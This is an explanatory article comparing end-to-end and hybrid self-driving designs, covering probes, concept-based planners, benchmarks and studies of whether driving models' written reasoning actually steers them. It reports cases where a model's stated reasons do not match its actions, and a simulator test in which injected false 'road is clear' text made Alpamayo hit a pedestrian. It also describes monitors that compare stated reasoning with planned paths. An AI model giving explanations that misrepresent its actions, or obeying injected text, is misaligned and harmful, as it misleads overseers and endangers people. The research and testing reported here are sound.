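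Labels that explain a decision are even more expensive. NVIDIA, which publishes open driving models, says annotators review footage from several cameras over time, identify the road users that matter and explain how each one affects the car. The company now offers a large model that proposes these labels, which it says can shorten the work from months to days. In NVIDIA's own test, the proposed labels scored 0.652 for similarity to those of experts. Automatic labelling therefore weakens the cost argument for leaving out explicit objects, though a network trained on such labels may learn their mistakes.

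Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, expects the company to expand quickly because it doesn't have to map roads or write code for local quirks, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Wayve says it has tested its driving system in hundreds of cities without such preparation. It also designed the system to work with a wide range of sensors and chips, so that it could license the software to almost any carmaker. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argued that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee.

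This is a good argument against systems that need a detailed map made in advance, but a weaker one against explicit lanes, since a hybrid like VAD works out the lanes from its cameras as it drives. Signs are a bigger difficulty for hybrids. If a country uses a sign that is missing from the network's list of classes, engineers have to add the class and label examples before the network can report it. A pure model could learn from recordings how local drivers respond to the sign, without anyone naming it. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy, but added, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

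### Two billion inputs and two outputs

Elluswamy also explained why this approach is difficult. At a stop sign, a driver has to remember who arrived first, so the network needs a history of perhaps 30 seconds. With eight 5-megapixel cameras, that is roughly two billion *tokens*, the chunks into which a network divides its input. The network has to turn these into two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. It has to learn which parts of the input explain the human driver's actions, and it can easily learn *spurious correlations* instead, which are patterns that match those actions but don't cause them.

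As a simplified example, suppose that each token were a random yes-or-no signal and that the training data contained 20 moments at which the driver either braked or didn't. The probability that a given signal would match all 20 decisions is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Among two billion signals, around 1,900 would match all 20 by chance. With 40 moments, the expected number would fall to about 0.002.

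More data therefore removes pure coincidences very quickly, which supports Tesla's confidence in its fleet data. But it doesn't remove a misleading pattern that recurs in every recording of careful driving, such as the stop-sign shortcut that ChauffeurNet's developers had to guard against.

Explicit training targets are one way to steer a network towards the right causes. Tesla's network also generates a 3D model of its surroundings, and Elluswamy says this helps it learn the correct correlations because it ties particular pixels to a particular vehicle. This is close to the usual argument for auxiliary supervision, so Tesla and the builders of hybrids disagree partly about which extra targets to use and whether the network should keep producing those outputs on the road.

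### Waymo's replies, and what EMMA showed

Part of Tesla's argument for leaving out explicit objects doesn't apply to Waymo's design, because Waymo's planner receives embeddings as well as objects. Information about a chicken's legs could reach the planner through the embeddings, even if the object list has no field for legs.

Waymo also says it has tried purely end-to-end designs. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that they had fallen short of the company's "safety bar", given the size of its operations. He argued that even the largest AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't retry after a mistake. Waymo's staff have a great deal of relevant experience, but Axios reported no figures from the company's trials. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry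 favour a company with years of testing behind it.

Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that a monolithic design, like that of Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA, "makes it very easy to get started" but is inadequate for full autonomy. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how EMMA wrote out a four-part rationale before its trajectory. According to Understanding AI, EMMA showed that models of this type are much better than a traditional modular system at handling scenes that require an understanding of the whole situation. If a police officer is directing traffic around a crash, for example, the car has to interpret hand signals and work out what other drivers are likely to do.

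EMMA's weaknesses were speed and geometry. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so its responses can be slow and their timing hard to predict. Models of this kind can also misplace objects, overlook them or report objects that aren't there. Elluswamy's point about predictable response times therefore doesn't extend to a network that writes out its reasoning before each action. EMMA is weaker evidence against pure models in general, because it was an early prototype built on a general-purpose language model, and Tesla's network doesn't have to generate text to drive.

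### How pure are the pure systems?

Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no details of how it works, but noted that Wayve had written in 2024 about an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that could use additional types of sensor. Understanding AI thought this sounded a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder. The Reuters story in Claims Journal says that Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it.

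Wayve's system is a hybrid under the definitions used here if its map records road users and their positions in a defined format. If the map is instead a grid of learned numbers, the system is a pure end-to-end model with a specialised component. It is unclear from either account which kind of map the system uses.

Tesla's Elluswamy says that engineers can attach explicit reasoning, including the positions and likely movements of vehicles, to the network during training and detach it when the car drives. Such a network has auxiliary supervision in training but is a pure end-to-end model on the road. NVIDIA's PARA-Drive works in much the same way when engineers switch off all its heads except the planner. Although the two companies describe their philosophies very differently, these two designs may differ mainly in which outputs the engineers leave running.

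### What a probe reveals

Carmakers that buy a pure system want to know how it reaches its decisions. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in its Elgrand van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that the system was the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into", according to Claims Journal.

Elluswamy answers this worry by saying that engineers can attach probes. A *probe* is usually a small network trained to decode a particular quantity, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, from the embeddings of a larger network without changing that network. If the probe works on scenes it wasn't trained on, the embeddings must contain the information. Elluswamy uses the word more loosely, for any extra output that lets engineers examine what the network represents.

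One of Tesla's probes reconstructs the scene in 3D using Gaussian splatting, the technique behind the HUGSIM benchmark. The standard method can take 30 minutes or more to model a scene, and the result looks poor from viewpoints far from the original cameras. Elluswamy says that Tesla's version takes hundreds of milliseconds and looks much better from new viewpoints. Engineers can move around the reconstruction and see where the network has placed each vehicle. Another probe has the network produce text. At a road closure, for example, the network can identify the detour sign in the video and output that the car must turn left. Generating that much text takes too long while the car is moving, but Tesla can generate it offline and train the driving network on the results.

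These tools can show that a network has missed something. If a pedestrian is missing from the reconstruction, engineers have a good starting point for their investigation. A reconstruction that includes the pedestrian is much harder to interpret, because the network may not have used that information in its decision.

A small example shows why. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, z₁, which is 1 if a pedestrian is on the road, and z₂, which is 1 if the car ahead is braking. The planner computes

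braking = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

and training has produced w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. This can happen if the car ahead always braked for pedestrians in the recordings. A probe can read z₁ perfectly, so the engineers conclude that the car takes account of pedestrians. In fact, it will brake for one only if the car ahead does. To discover this, they would have to change z₁ while keeping everything else the same and observe that the braking doesn't change. The test for whether a network uses a piece of information is to intervene on it. Decoding it is not enough.

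Hybrids have the same problem whenever the planner can bypass the object list, as it can in PARA-Drive and UniAD. A pedestrian in the list may have had no effect on the plan.

A validation layer can still use such a list as long as it is accurate and available in time. A probe could supply one if it ran quickly and reliably in the car. The pure system would then be producing a structured scene while driving, which would make it a hybrid.

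### A planner that has to use its own explanation

One way to ensure that an explanation matches the decision is to compute the decision from the explanation. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this with their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which fits into the middle of an existing learned planner. They described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a preprint from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional that was published in *Nature* in September 2026.

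Normally the planner turns its embeddings z directly into a trajectory, h(z). CW-Net first turns z into scores, c(z), for concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and then uses these scores to produce the trajectory, h′(c(z)). Momchil Tomov, one of the researchers, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the final stage acts only on the concepts. If so, a change in z that leaves every score the same can't affect the plan. The researchers trained the concept classifier on 130 million labelled scenes and designed the system to copy the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

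The team then installed CW-Net in a Motional test vehicle, with a safety driver at the wheel and a display showing the active concepts. The vehicle used an early experimental planner with known gaps. MIT News reports that these tests took place on a private track, while Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

In one test, the vehicle kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the vehicle still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one.

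In the other case, the vehicle reliably stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. CW-Net's display indicated that it wasn't. Later analysis confirmed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the vehicle. According to MIT News, the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov says that the vehicle did detect the cyclist but that the planner didn't base its decisions on the detection. In his account, an engineer who checked only the list of detected objects would have found the cyclist there and concluded that the system was working correctly.

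The planner that Kenny and colleagues studied works from a list of objects, not camera images, which makes this case a particular problem for anyone who hopes that explicit inputs will make a planner transparent. An object list limits what a planner can respond to, but the planner may still ignore some of the objects on it.

In a larger online study, people without specialist training watched real driving situations from Las Vegas, and CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their predictions of what the vehicle would do. Driving performance dropped only slightly, with Tomov reporting a difference of less than 1% when the team benchmarked CW-Net against leading driving algorithms.

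CW-Net's guarantee, however, covers only the planner with the wrapper installed. A copy that drives almost as well as the original may still base its decisions on different factors. The concept names can also mislead, because a score may determine the plan without corresponding to anything on the road, as with the stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

### Does written reasoning steer the car?

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models provide explanations in ordinary language. They are *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions. Each trajectory comes with a *chain-of-causation* trace, a short statement of the decision and its cause, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 2-billion-parameter network that turns its internal state into a trajectory.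 NVIDIA says the trace gives insight into why the model made a decision and helps engineers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also answer questions about a scene and draw boxes around the objects it mentions. In NVIDIA's test, its boxes scored 0.71 for overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.17 for a general-purpose model of similar size. This supports the claim that structure can be recovered on request. But the boxes only mark positions in a camera image, so they don't by themselves give a validation layer an object's distance or speed.

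NVIDIA's scores measure how well the text matches reference answers and how close the trajectory is to a recorded one. A model could score well on both even if its text had no influence on its driving. Alpamayo's trajectory network receives information from the camera images as well as from the text, so it could produce a trajectory without relying on the reasons stated in the text.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested this influence in the CARLA simulator by replacing the models' reasoning with their own text. On an empty road, a statement that called for braking for a pedestrian reduced the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres. A statement that called for acceleration increased it by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting text about braking for a car as Alpamayo drove, it covered 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. So the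 meaning of the text affects what Alpamayo does.

The result was very different for ORION, another VLA model, whose stated intentions matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's but did not explain them. When the researchers shuffled the words of a text that had made ORION slow down into nonsense, the effect was almost exactly the same. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, nearly doubled the effect. ORION's text and driving agreed because both responded to the same images, so the closer match does not make it more trustworthy than Alpamayo.

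Alpamayo's closer link between text and driving is a serious drawback when the text is false. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the false text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. When the obstacle was a car blocking the lane, the false text had no effect. Alpamayo was trained on real images and was driving in an unfamiliar simulator, which probably made it rely more on text than it normally would. The researchers therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

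On real driving scenes, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a weaker influence. They edited each model's reasoning and compared the resulting change in its trajectory with the change from blanking out its cameras. They also subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so that only the change in meaning counted. The most effective edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres from blanking the cameras. For ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA, removing the text or replacing it with filler had more effect than changing its meaning.

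Manalu and colleagues also compared stated directions with planned ones. When Alpamayo 1.5's text specified a move to the left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This figure probably overstates the mismatch because they judged direction by where the trajectory ended, so a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as having gone right. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 cases on the same dataset, but this may be because more of its statements concerned full turns.

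Training a model to drive better doesn't necessarily strengthen the link between its reasoning and its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a separate model to check whether each step of the reasoning fitted the scene, the previous step and the action, and used the results as a reward. By their measure, this made the reasoning 4% more faithful than the leading existing method did, while driving performance remained competitive. But they acknowledge that even perfectly consistent reasoning could be a rationalisation, because a network can write a consistent account while computing its trajectory in some other way.

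### Checking stated reasons against the planned path

A monitor could use reasoning text without knowing whether the text caused the plan. If the text reads "keep lane" and the trajectory leaves the lane, at least one of them is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested how well this check works on 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, collected from simulated drives in 3D scenes reconstructed from real recordings.

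The researchers first judged whether each text was fit to serve as a standard. It had to describe the scene accurately, propose a safe manoeuvre and make logical sense. A third of the texts failed, and 43 of the 50 failures involved claims that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. The reasoning was sound in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

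Among the 100 sound texts, 26 didn't match the trajectory. So only 74 of the original 150 pairs, about half, had reasoning that was both sound and consistent with the plan. The researchers chose scenes to cover a wide range of situations, so the proportion in everyday driving could be quite different. The mismatched trajectories were unsafe more often (7 of 26) than the matched ones (2 of 74).

Yu and colleagues then built three automatic monitors and ran them on the 100 pairs with sound reasoning. One converted the text and the trajectory into standard labels and compared the labels. The other two asked an AI model to judge whether the text and trajectory matched. The first of these gave the judge only the car's planned positions and motion, and the second added each point's position relative to the lane, taken from a detailed map. The table gives results for the monitors, using the best-performing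 judge, Claude Opus 5.5, and for a simple safety monitor that ignores the text and raises an alarm if the car could reach another road user within two seconds.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms on safe plans (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| AI judge, car's motion only | 18 | 5 | 28 |
| AI judge, motion and lanes | 21 | 7 | 18 |
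| Two-second distance rule | – | 4 | 33 |

Lane information helped all four of the AI judges tested. With it, a small model with 4 billion parameters was better at finding mismatches than Opus 5.5 was without it. In one case, the text called for a nudge to the left, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Because the road curved to the right, the trajectory still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seemed to contradict the text when the lane was ignored.

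With only nine unsafe plans, these rates are very uncertain. The monitor also raised false alarms on 18 of 91 safe plans, so it couldn't be allowed to brake the car at every alarm. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the judge, and did not clearly outperform the version without lanes. Its design also means it can miss a dangerous plan that matches its stated reason.

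The most telling result for the dispute between pure and hybrid designs is that the monitor needed explicit lanes from outside the model. Until the researchers supplied them, Alpamayo's text and trajectory were hard to compare. Some of the remaining errors involved the instruction to keep distance from the vehicle ahead, which a monitor can't check properly without that vehicle's position. The lanes in the experiment came from the simulator's map, but on the road they would have to come from a stored map or from a network that outputs lanes as it drives.

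## Does training on objects, lanes and signs make a car drive better?

It usually does, but the size of the benefit depends on what else the network learns from. Labels for objects, lanes and signs help a great deal when the only other training target is a human driver's path, but much less, and sometimes not at all, when the encoder also learns from a strong pretrained vision model. There is less evidence that a car has to output objects, lanes and signs while driving to drive well, because most experiments change only the training.

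### Early results, and a network that could not see

In 2023 Hu and colleagues compared versions of UniAD trained on different sets of tasks. The planner did best when it was trained jointly with all the perception and prediction tasks. This was influential evidence for hybrids, but it came from open-loop tests on nuScenes, where a network can score well with very little information. For example, a network can predict from speed alone that a car travelling at 10 metres per second on a clear road will be about 30 metres further on in three seconds.

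Planners given only the car's own motion matched full systems on the distance metric, but *MAP* (Yin, Kan and Watzenig, 2025) notes that later analysis showed they were very sensitive to small changes in that input.

Planners with no view of the road do poorly in closed-loop tests. In their study of traffic lights and signs, Zhang and colleagues list Bench2Drive results for one such planner, AD-MLP, which had a driving score of 18 out of 100 and completed no route successfully. UniAD scored 46 and succeeded on 16% of routes. On NAVSIM-v1, also scored out of 100, a network with no view of the road gets 65.6 and UniAD gets 83.4.

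On nuScenes, training with the labels can even appear to worsen distance error while reducing collisions. In the same study's comparison, BEV-Planner, which trains without any auxiliary tasks, had an average error of 0.46 metres, against 0.69 for UniAD, but its collision rate was 0.49%, four times UniAD's 0.12%.

### Adding one kind of label at a time

Wozniak, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PRIX*, ran one of the simplest tests. PRIX is a small camera-only planner with 37 million parameters. The researchers trained it with different combinations of targets and scored each version on NAVSIM-v1:

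| Training targets | NAVSIM-v1 score |
|---|---|
| Human path only | 70.4 |
| Path and object boxes | 82.3 |
| Path and map segmentation | 85.7 |
| Path, boxes and segmentation | 86.9 |
| Path, boxes, segmentation and object classes | 87.8 |

Segmentation here means labelling each point of a map as, for example, drivable road or lane boundary. When trained only to match the human path, PRIX scored less than 5 points higher than the network with no view of the road. Adding all the labels raised its score by 17.4 points. Replacing PRIX's planner with a much simpler one, while keeping the labels, lowered the score by only 2.7 points.

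The gains from these labels also overlap. Boxes alone added 11.9 points and segmentation alone added 15.3, but together they added 16.5, far less than the sum of 27.2. This makes sense if both mainly train the encoder to locate things. A human path provides only 24 numbers per scene (a position and heading at eight moments), whereas segmentation provides a class for every point on the map.

PRIX's results probably overstate how much most planners need labels, because PRIX doesn't use the cameras' known positions and angles. It has to learn from its training targets how places in the image correspond to places on the road. Without boxes and segmentation, it has to learn both this and how to drive from the human path. A planner that is given the camera geometry has less to learn.

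In *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, Song and Hwang (2026) pretrained the encoder of VAD-Tiny on various targets, then trained the whole model with its usual labels and tested it open-loop on nuScenes. Without pretraining, the average error was 0.66 metres and the collision rate was 0.51%. Pretraining on object boxes reduced these to 0.52 metres and 0.24%. Map labels alone reduced the collision rate to 0.33% but increased the error to 0.69 metres. Boxes and map labels together gave 0.50 metres and 0.19%.

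Song and Hwang's own method, PAVER, replaces human labels with lidar measurements. It marks each cell of a bird's-eye-view grid as free, occupied or unknown, and generates simple candidate motions, such as braking or turning at a fixed rate. For each point along each motion, the network learns to predict what fraction of the car's width would fall on occupied or unknown cells. This reduced collisions to 0.19%, as low as with boxes and maps together, although the distance error was higher at 0.60 metres.

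A crude description of free space can provide some of the benefit of detailed labels, but not reliably. With the larger VAD-Base, PAVER increased the collision rate from 0.31% to 0.40%. On nine closed-loop routes, it raised the driving score of a small version of UniAD from 48 to 59, mostly because the car got further, but the score for avoiding infractions fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The final training used object and map labels in every case, so PAVER was tested as a way to start training, not as a replacement for labels.

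### Lights and signs

Zhang and colleagues added labels for traffic lights and road signs to six existing planners. On nuScenes, VAD's average error fell from 0.72 to 0.63 metres and its collision rate from 0.22% to 0.17%. For ORION, the vision-language-action model whose written reasoning had little to do with its driving, the average error fell from 0.34 to 0.29 metres and the collision rate from 0.37% to 0.27%.

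The closed-loop results on Bench2Drive are more persuasive:

| Planner | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 42.3 | 15.0% |
| VAD with lights, signs and lane links | 56.4 | 21.3% |
| DriveTransformer | 63.5 | 35.0% |
| DriveTransformer with lights, signs and lane links | 68.3 | 39.6% |

Both planners also made slower progress. VAD's efficiency score, which rewards speed relative to other traffic, fell from 158 to 126. The researchers interpret this as a correction of aggressive, rule-breaking driving, which is plausible because the cars completed more routes. But they added lane links together with the lights and signs, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

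Another experiment added traffic lights, then signs, to Latent TransFuser, a camera-only planner that already trains on object and map labels. The test was navhard, the harder part of NAVSIM v2. It scores a plan in a difficult scene, then scores further plans from artificial images of where the car might have ended up. Adding lights raised the planner's score from 25.1 to 26.7, and adding signs as well raised it to 28.9, so the signs contributed more than the lights.

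Training the network to locate lights and signs without learning what kind they were gave a score of only 26.2, so the gain seems to depend on knowing their type, not just on having an extra task. The planner improved more at avoiding collisions than at obeying traffic lights. In the second stage of the test, its collision-avoidance score rose from 77.7 to 80.9, while its traffic-light score rose from 98.0 to 98.9. Perhaps signs help the network recognise a junction's layout and predict where other vehicles will go, though the experiment did not test this.

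The benefit persisted with more training data. DrivoR, a more recent planner that learns without object or lane labels, scored 48.3 on navhard. Simulated training data raised its score to 54.6, and adding labels for lights and signs raised it to 57.9. The corresponding scores for Latent TransFuser were 25.1, 33.6 and 36.9. The labels added 3.3 points for both planners with the simulated data, compared with 3.5 for DrivoR and 3.8 for Latent TransFuser without it, so the simulated data replaced only a little of the labels' benefit.

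### Learning from a pretrained vision model instead

The strongest case for leaving out the labels comes from *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, which introduces a training method called ViRA. A large vision model, already trained on a huge collection of images, processes the same camera images as the planner. Extra loss terms push the planner's encoder to represent the scene in a similar way:

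L = L_planner + L_spatial + 0.1 · L_scene

L_planner is the planner's usual loss, which may or may not use object and map labels. For L_spatial, the pretrained model gives each image patch a set of weights that measure how strongly that patch relates to every other patch. The loss grows as the weights from the planner's encoder diverge from these. L_scene makes the encoder's summary of a scene resemble the pretrained model's summary of that scene more than its summaries of other scenes. Engineers remove the pretrained model after training, so the network in the car is no larger or slower.

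The researchers applied this to TransFuser, which normally learns from object boxes and map segmentation as well as paths driven by humans. They trained it with and without the box and map labels, using five different pretrained models, and scored it on navtest, the larger and more ordinary part of NAVSIM v2.

| Pretrained model | With object and map labels | Without them | Benefit of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
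| None | 83.6 | 82.6 | 1.0 |
| DVGT | 89.0 | 88.2 | 0.8 |
| VGGT | 89.3 | 87.6 | 1.7 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 89.1 | 87.2 | 1.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.8 | 89.1 | −0.3 |
| SAM 3 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

The choice of pretrained model hardly mattered when the planner was trained with labels: the five scores fell within 0.5 points of one another, compared with 2.7 points without labels. Labels mostly helped planners that learned less from their pretrained model, and they made no useful difference with DINOv3. DINOv3 is itself trained on images without human labels, so the planner didn't gain knowledge of objects and lanes indirectly from annotations used to train DINOv3 either. Replacing the pretrained model with a randomly initialised one lowered scores below those of the ordinary planner, both with labels and without.

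In the first row, TransFuser had no pretrained model to imitate, yet removing the labels lowered its score by only 1 point, compared with 17.4 for PRIX. The two tests use different scoring rules, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. How much labels help depends heavily on the network, so neither figure should be generalized to all planners.

DiffusionDrive generates a path by starting from rough, noisy candidates and refining them. Combined with DINOv3 and trained without object or map labels, it scored 92.3 on navtest. With labels and various pretrained models, the same planner scored between 91.3 and 91.9. This is good evidence that a planner can do without the labels on this test.

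The claim that the planner's score of 92.3 beats the previous best by 1.9 points is less secure. The planner scores 98.2 for progress, while recent rivals score between 87 and 91. Human drivers get 97.8 for progress in the ViRA results but 87.4 in those of Wozniak and colleagues, which suggests the two groups used different versions of the measure. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the averaged part of the score, so a 10-point difference could account for about 3 points overall. The comparison of TransFuser with and without labels doesn't have this problem, because its progress scores are all about 98.

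Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-JEPA*, obtained a similar result from driving video. They hid parts of the clips and trained an encoder on 330 hours of driving to predict the embeddings of the missing parts. A simple planner on top of this encoder, trained only on human paths, scored 89.0 on NAVSIM-v1, compared with 83.8 to 86.1 for earlier planners without perception labels. The Drive-JEPA planner also scored higher than PRIX did with all its labels, although the Drive-JEPA encoder alone has 307 million parameters, about eight times as many as the whole of PRIX.

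### Looking along the planned path

*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out object and lane labels. A left turn and a straight path depend on different parts of the scene, so its planner examines different parts of the images for each candidate trajectory. It first proposes 64 trajectories from a coarse summary of the camera images. For each one, it calculates where a 3-metre-wide corridor along the path would appear in the images, then examines those areas in full detail. It uses what it finds to adjust the trajectory and to choose among the candidates.

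On NAVSIM-v1, this raised the score from 88.2 to 94.2. Examining the same number of areas at random lowered it to 83.2. Examining every area gave 90.2, so the planner did better when it used only the relevant areas. The method needs the cameras' exact positions and angles, from which GGDriver calculates some of what PRIX has to learn from labels.

In closed loop on Bench2Drive, GGDriver scored 72.2 and completed 45% of routes successfully. That is better than DriveTransformer with lights, signs and lane links, and much better than UniAD. A planner without labels can therefore do well in closed loop too, not only in open-loop tests. But GGDriver differs from DriveTransformer and UniAD in many other ways, including its pretrained image encoder, so its lead doesn't show that leaving out the labels helped. When Sun and colleagues added GGDriver's mechanism to DiffusionDrive, which does learn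 from object and map labels, DiffusionDrive's navhard score rose from 27.5 to 30.1.

GGDriver also relies on explicit structure more than "perception-free" suggests. On NAVSIM, the part that ranks trajectories learns from scores calculated by the benchmark's evaluation code, which checks each trajectory against recorded vehicles and road boundaries. The network never receives a box or a lane as a training target, but the scores still require descriptions of the objects and lanes in the training scenes. Training on human paths alone would have given the network much less information about which of its 64 proposals were dangerous.

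### Perception as a teacher that stays behind

A team at Simon Fraser University tested a design between the two. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, used perception programs to shape the encoder during training, then removed them before driving. They tried two forms of guidance:

- **Segmentation guidance** uses a separate program to label each part of the image. The encoder learns to suppress information associated with sky, vegetation and buildings, while keeping what distinguishes roads, vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lights.
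- **Detection guidance** compares whole scenes. If two scenes have similar vehicles near the car's path, a similar route and a similar human trajectory, the encoder learns to give them similar embeddings, even if the streets look different.

Detection guidance raised DrivoR's navhard score from 46.3 to 47.7. Segmentation guidance raised it to 46.7, and using both raised it to 47.4, slightly less than detection alone. On navtest in NAVSIM-v1, the score changed by no more than 0.3 points for any version of any planner.

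The researchers trained most versions five times from different random starting points, which is unusual in this field, and trained the version with detection guidance three times. DrivoR's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0. If the scores with detection guidance vary as much as DrivoR's, the standard error of the difference is √(1.0²/5 + 1.0²/3), or about 0.73. The gain of 1.4 from detection guidance is then just under two standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The gain of 0.4 from segmentation guidance, taken alone, could easily be chance.

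Segmentation guidance improved all six planners tested, by between 0.3 and 1.0 points. If the guidance did nothing and each result were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. Detection guidance helped the two planners with separate embeddings for the whole scene, but when used alone it lowered the scores of the other four, including PRIX. In those four, the guidance altered the same features they use to plan.

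The team also tried removing the background directly, by scaling down each patch of DrivoR's input images according to how much sky, vegetation or building it contained. The score fell from 46.3 to 42.9. The encoder evidently uses buildings for context, though an engineer might reasonably assume that a car doesn't need to see them. This supports the argument that people are poor judges of what a network needs. Guiding the encoder with labels while letting it learn what to discard worked better than deciding in advance what to remove.

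### What the benchmarks leave out

Navtest barely tests whether a car obeys traffic lights. In the ViRA results, TransFuser, DiffusionDrive and a third planner called Rap* all score 99.8% for traffic-light compliance before any improvement. The planner with no view of the road scores 99.6% in the comparison by Wozniak and colleagues, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether learning to recognise lights is useful. The finding that DINOv3 can replace object and map labels on navtest therefore doesn't show that it can replace labels for lights and signs, which TransFuser's usual labels don't include anyway.

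Scores on NAVSIM-v1 also have little room left to improve. Human drivers score 94.8, GGDriver scores 94.2, and DrivoR with simulated data, lights and signs scores 95.1, which doesn't show that DrivoR drives better than a person. Navhard leaves more room, but scores for the same planner vary between papers. DiffusionDrive, for example, gets 27.5, 29.4 or 30.5 depending on the paper. A difference of a point or two between planners from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

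A more serious problem is that the choice of test can reverse the planners' ranking. The ViRA paper tested three planners, none of them trained on HUGSIM, on navhard and in HUGSIM's closed loop.

| Planner, trained with ViRA | Object and map labels in training | Navhard score | HUGSIM score | Share of route completed in HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Yes | 31.7 | 24.8 | 39.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 35.8 | 28.6 | 43.3% |
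| Rap* | No | 49.2 | 10.3 | 12.4% |

The planner without perception labels is far ahead on navhard but far behind in HUGSIM. Differences other than the labels could have affected these results, because Rap* also uses four camera views instead of three, was trained for fewer passes through the data, and chooses from a fixed set of trajectories instead of generating its own.

Rap* may have failed to get further in HUGSIM partly because it drives cautiously. In the second stage of navhard, it scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions but only 69.3 for progress, while DiffusionDrive scored 80.5 and 97.5. Hanging back helps a car avoid a collision over the next few seconds, but a car that keeps doing it won't finish its route. This is a guess, since the published HUGSIM scores don't show the cause.

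### Does the car need the structured scene on the road?

Most of these experiments change only the training, and some planners, such as PARA-Drive, don't need their other outputs to drive. To find out whether a planner uses explicit objects or lanes, researchers have to remove or alter them while it is driving.

Yin and colleagues ran a similar test on UniV2X, a hybrid that combines a car's view with data from roadside sensors. They masked the output of one module at a time and found that the planner's average distance error depended little on the map, the tracker or the motion predictor. The error stayed at 3.46 metres with the map masked and fell slightly, to 3.43, with either of the other two masked.

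Masking the tracker or the motion predictor, however, raised the average collision rate from 0.34% to 0.74%, while masking the map raised it to 0.44%. These rates change in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, which implies around 675 test plans, so the increases amount to a handful of collisions. The increases are consistent with a planner that uses information about other road users only in the few cases where it matters, but there are too few collisions to be sure.

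Yin and colleagues then built MAP, which feeds map features directly to the planner. In an experiment with a fifth of the data, adding the map module reduced the average error from 3.22 to 2.88 metres and the share of plans leaving the road from 1.13% to 0.45%. But the collision rate rose from 1.35% to 2.48%. The researchers attribute the increase to having removed the tracking and prediction modules to simplify the system, but that can't explain it, because both versions lacked those modules. The planner may have learned to stay on the road but become worse at avoiding other vehicles, or the difference may be noise, since this test seems to have had only about 150 plans.

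Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that a planner can use explicit structure as it drives. On navhard, their version of Latent TransFuser receives its own predictions of lights and signs as an extra input. They corrupted this input by changing the distances, deleting some signs and adding false ones. The driving score fell as the corruption increased, so the planner was using the predictions. But the score always stayed above the original planner's, which suggests that a car that makes moderate mistakes in detecting signs can still drive at least as well as one that doesn't detect them.

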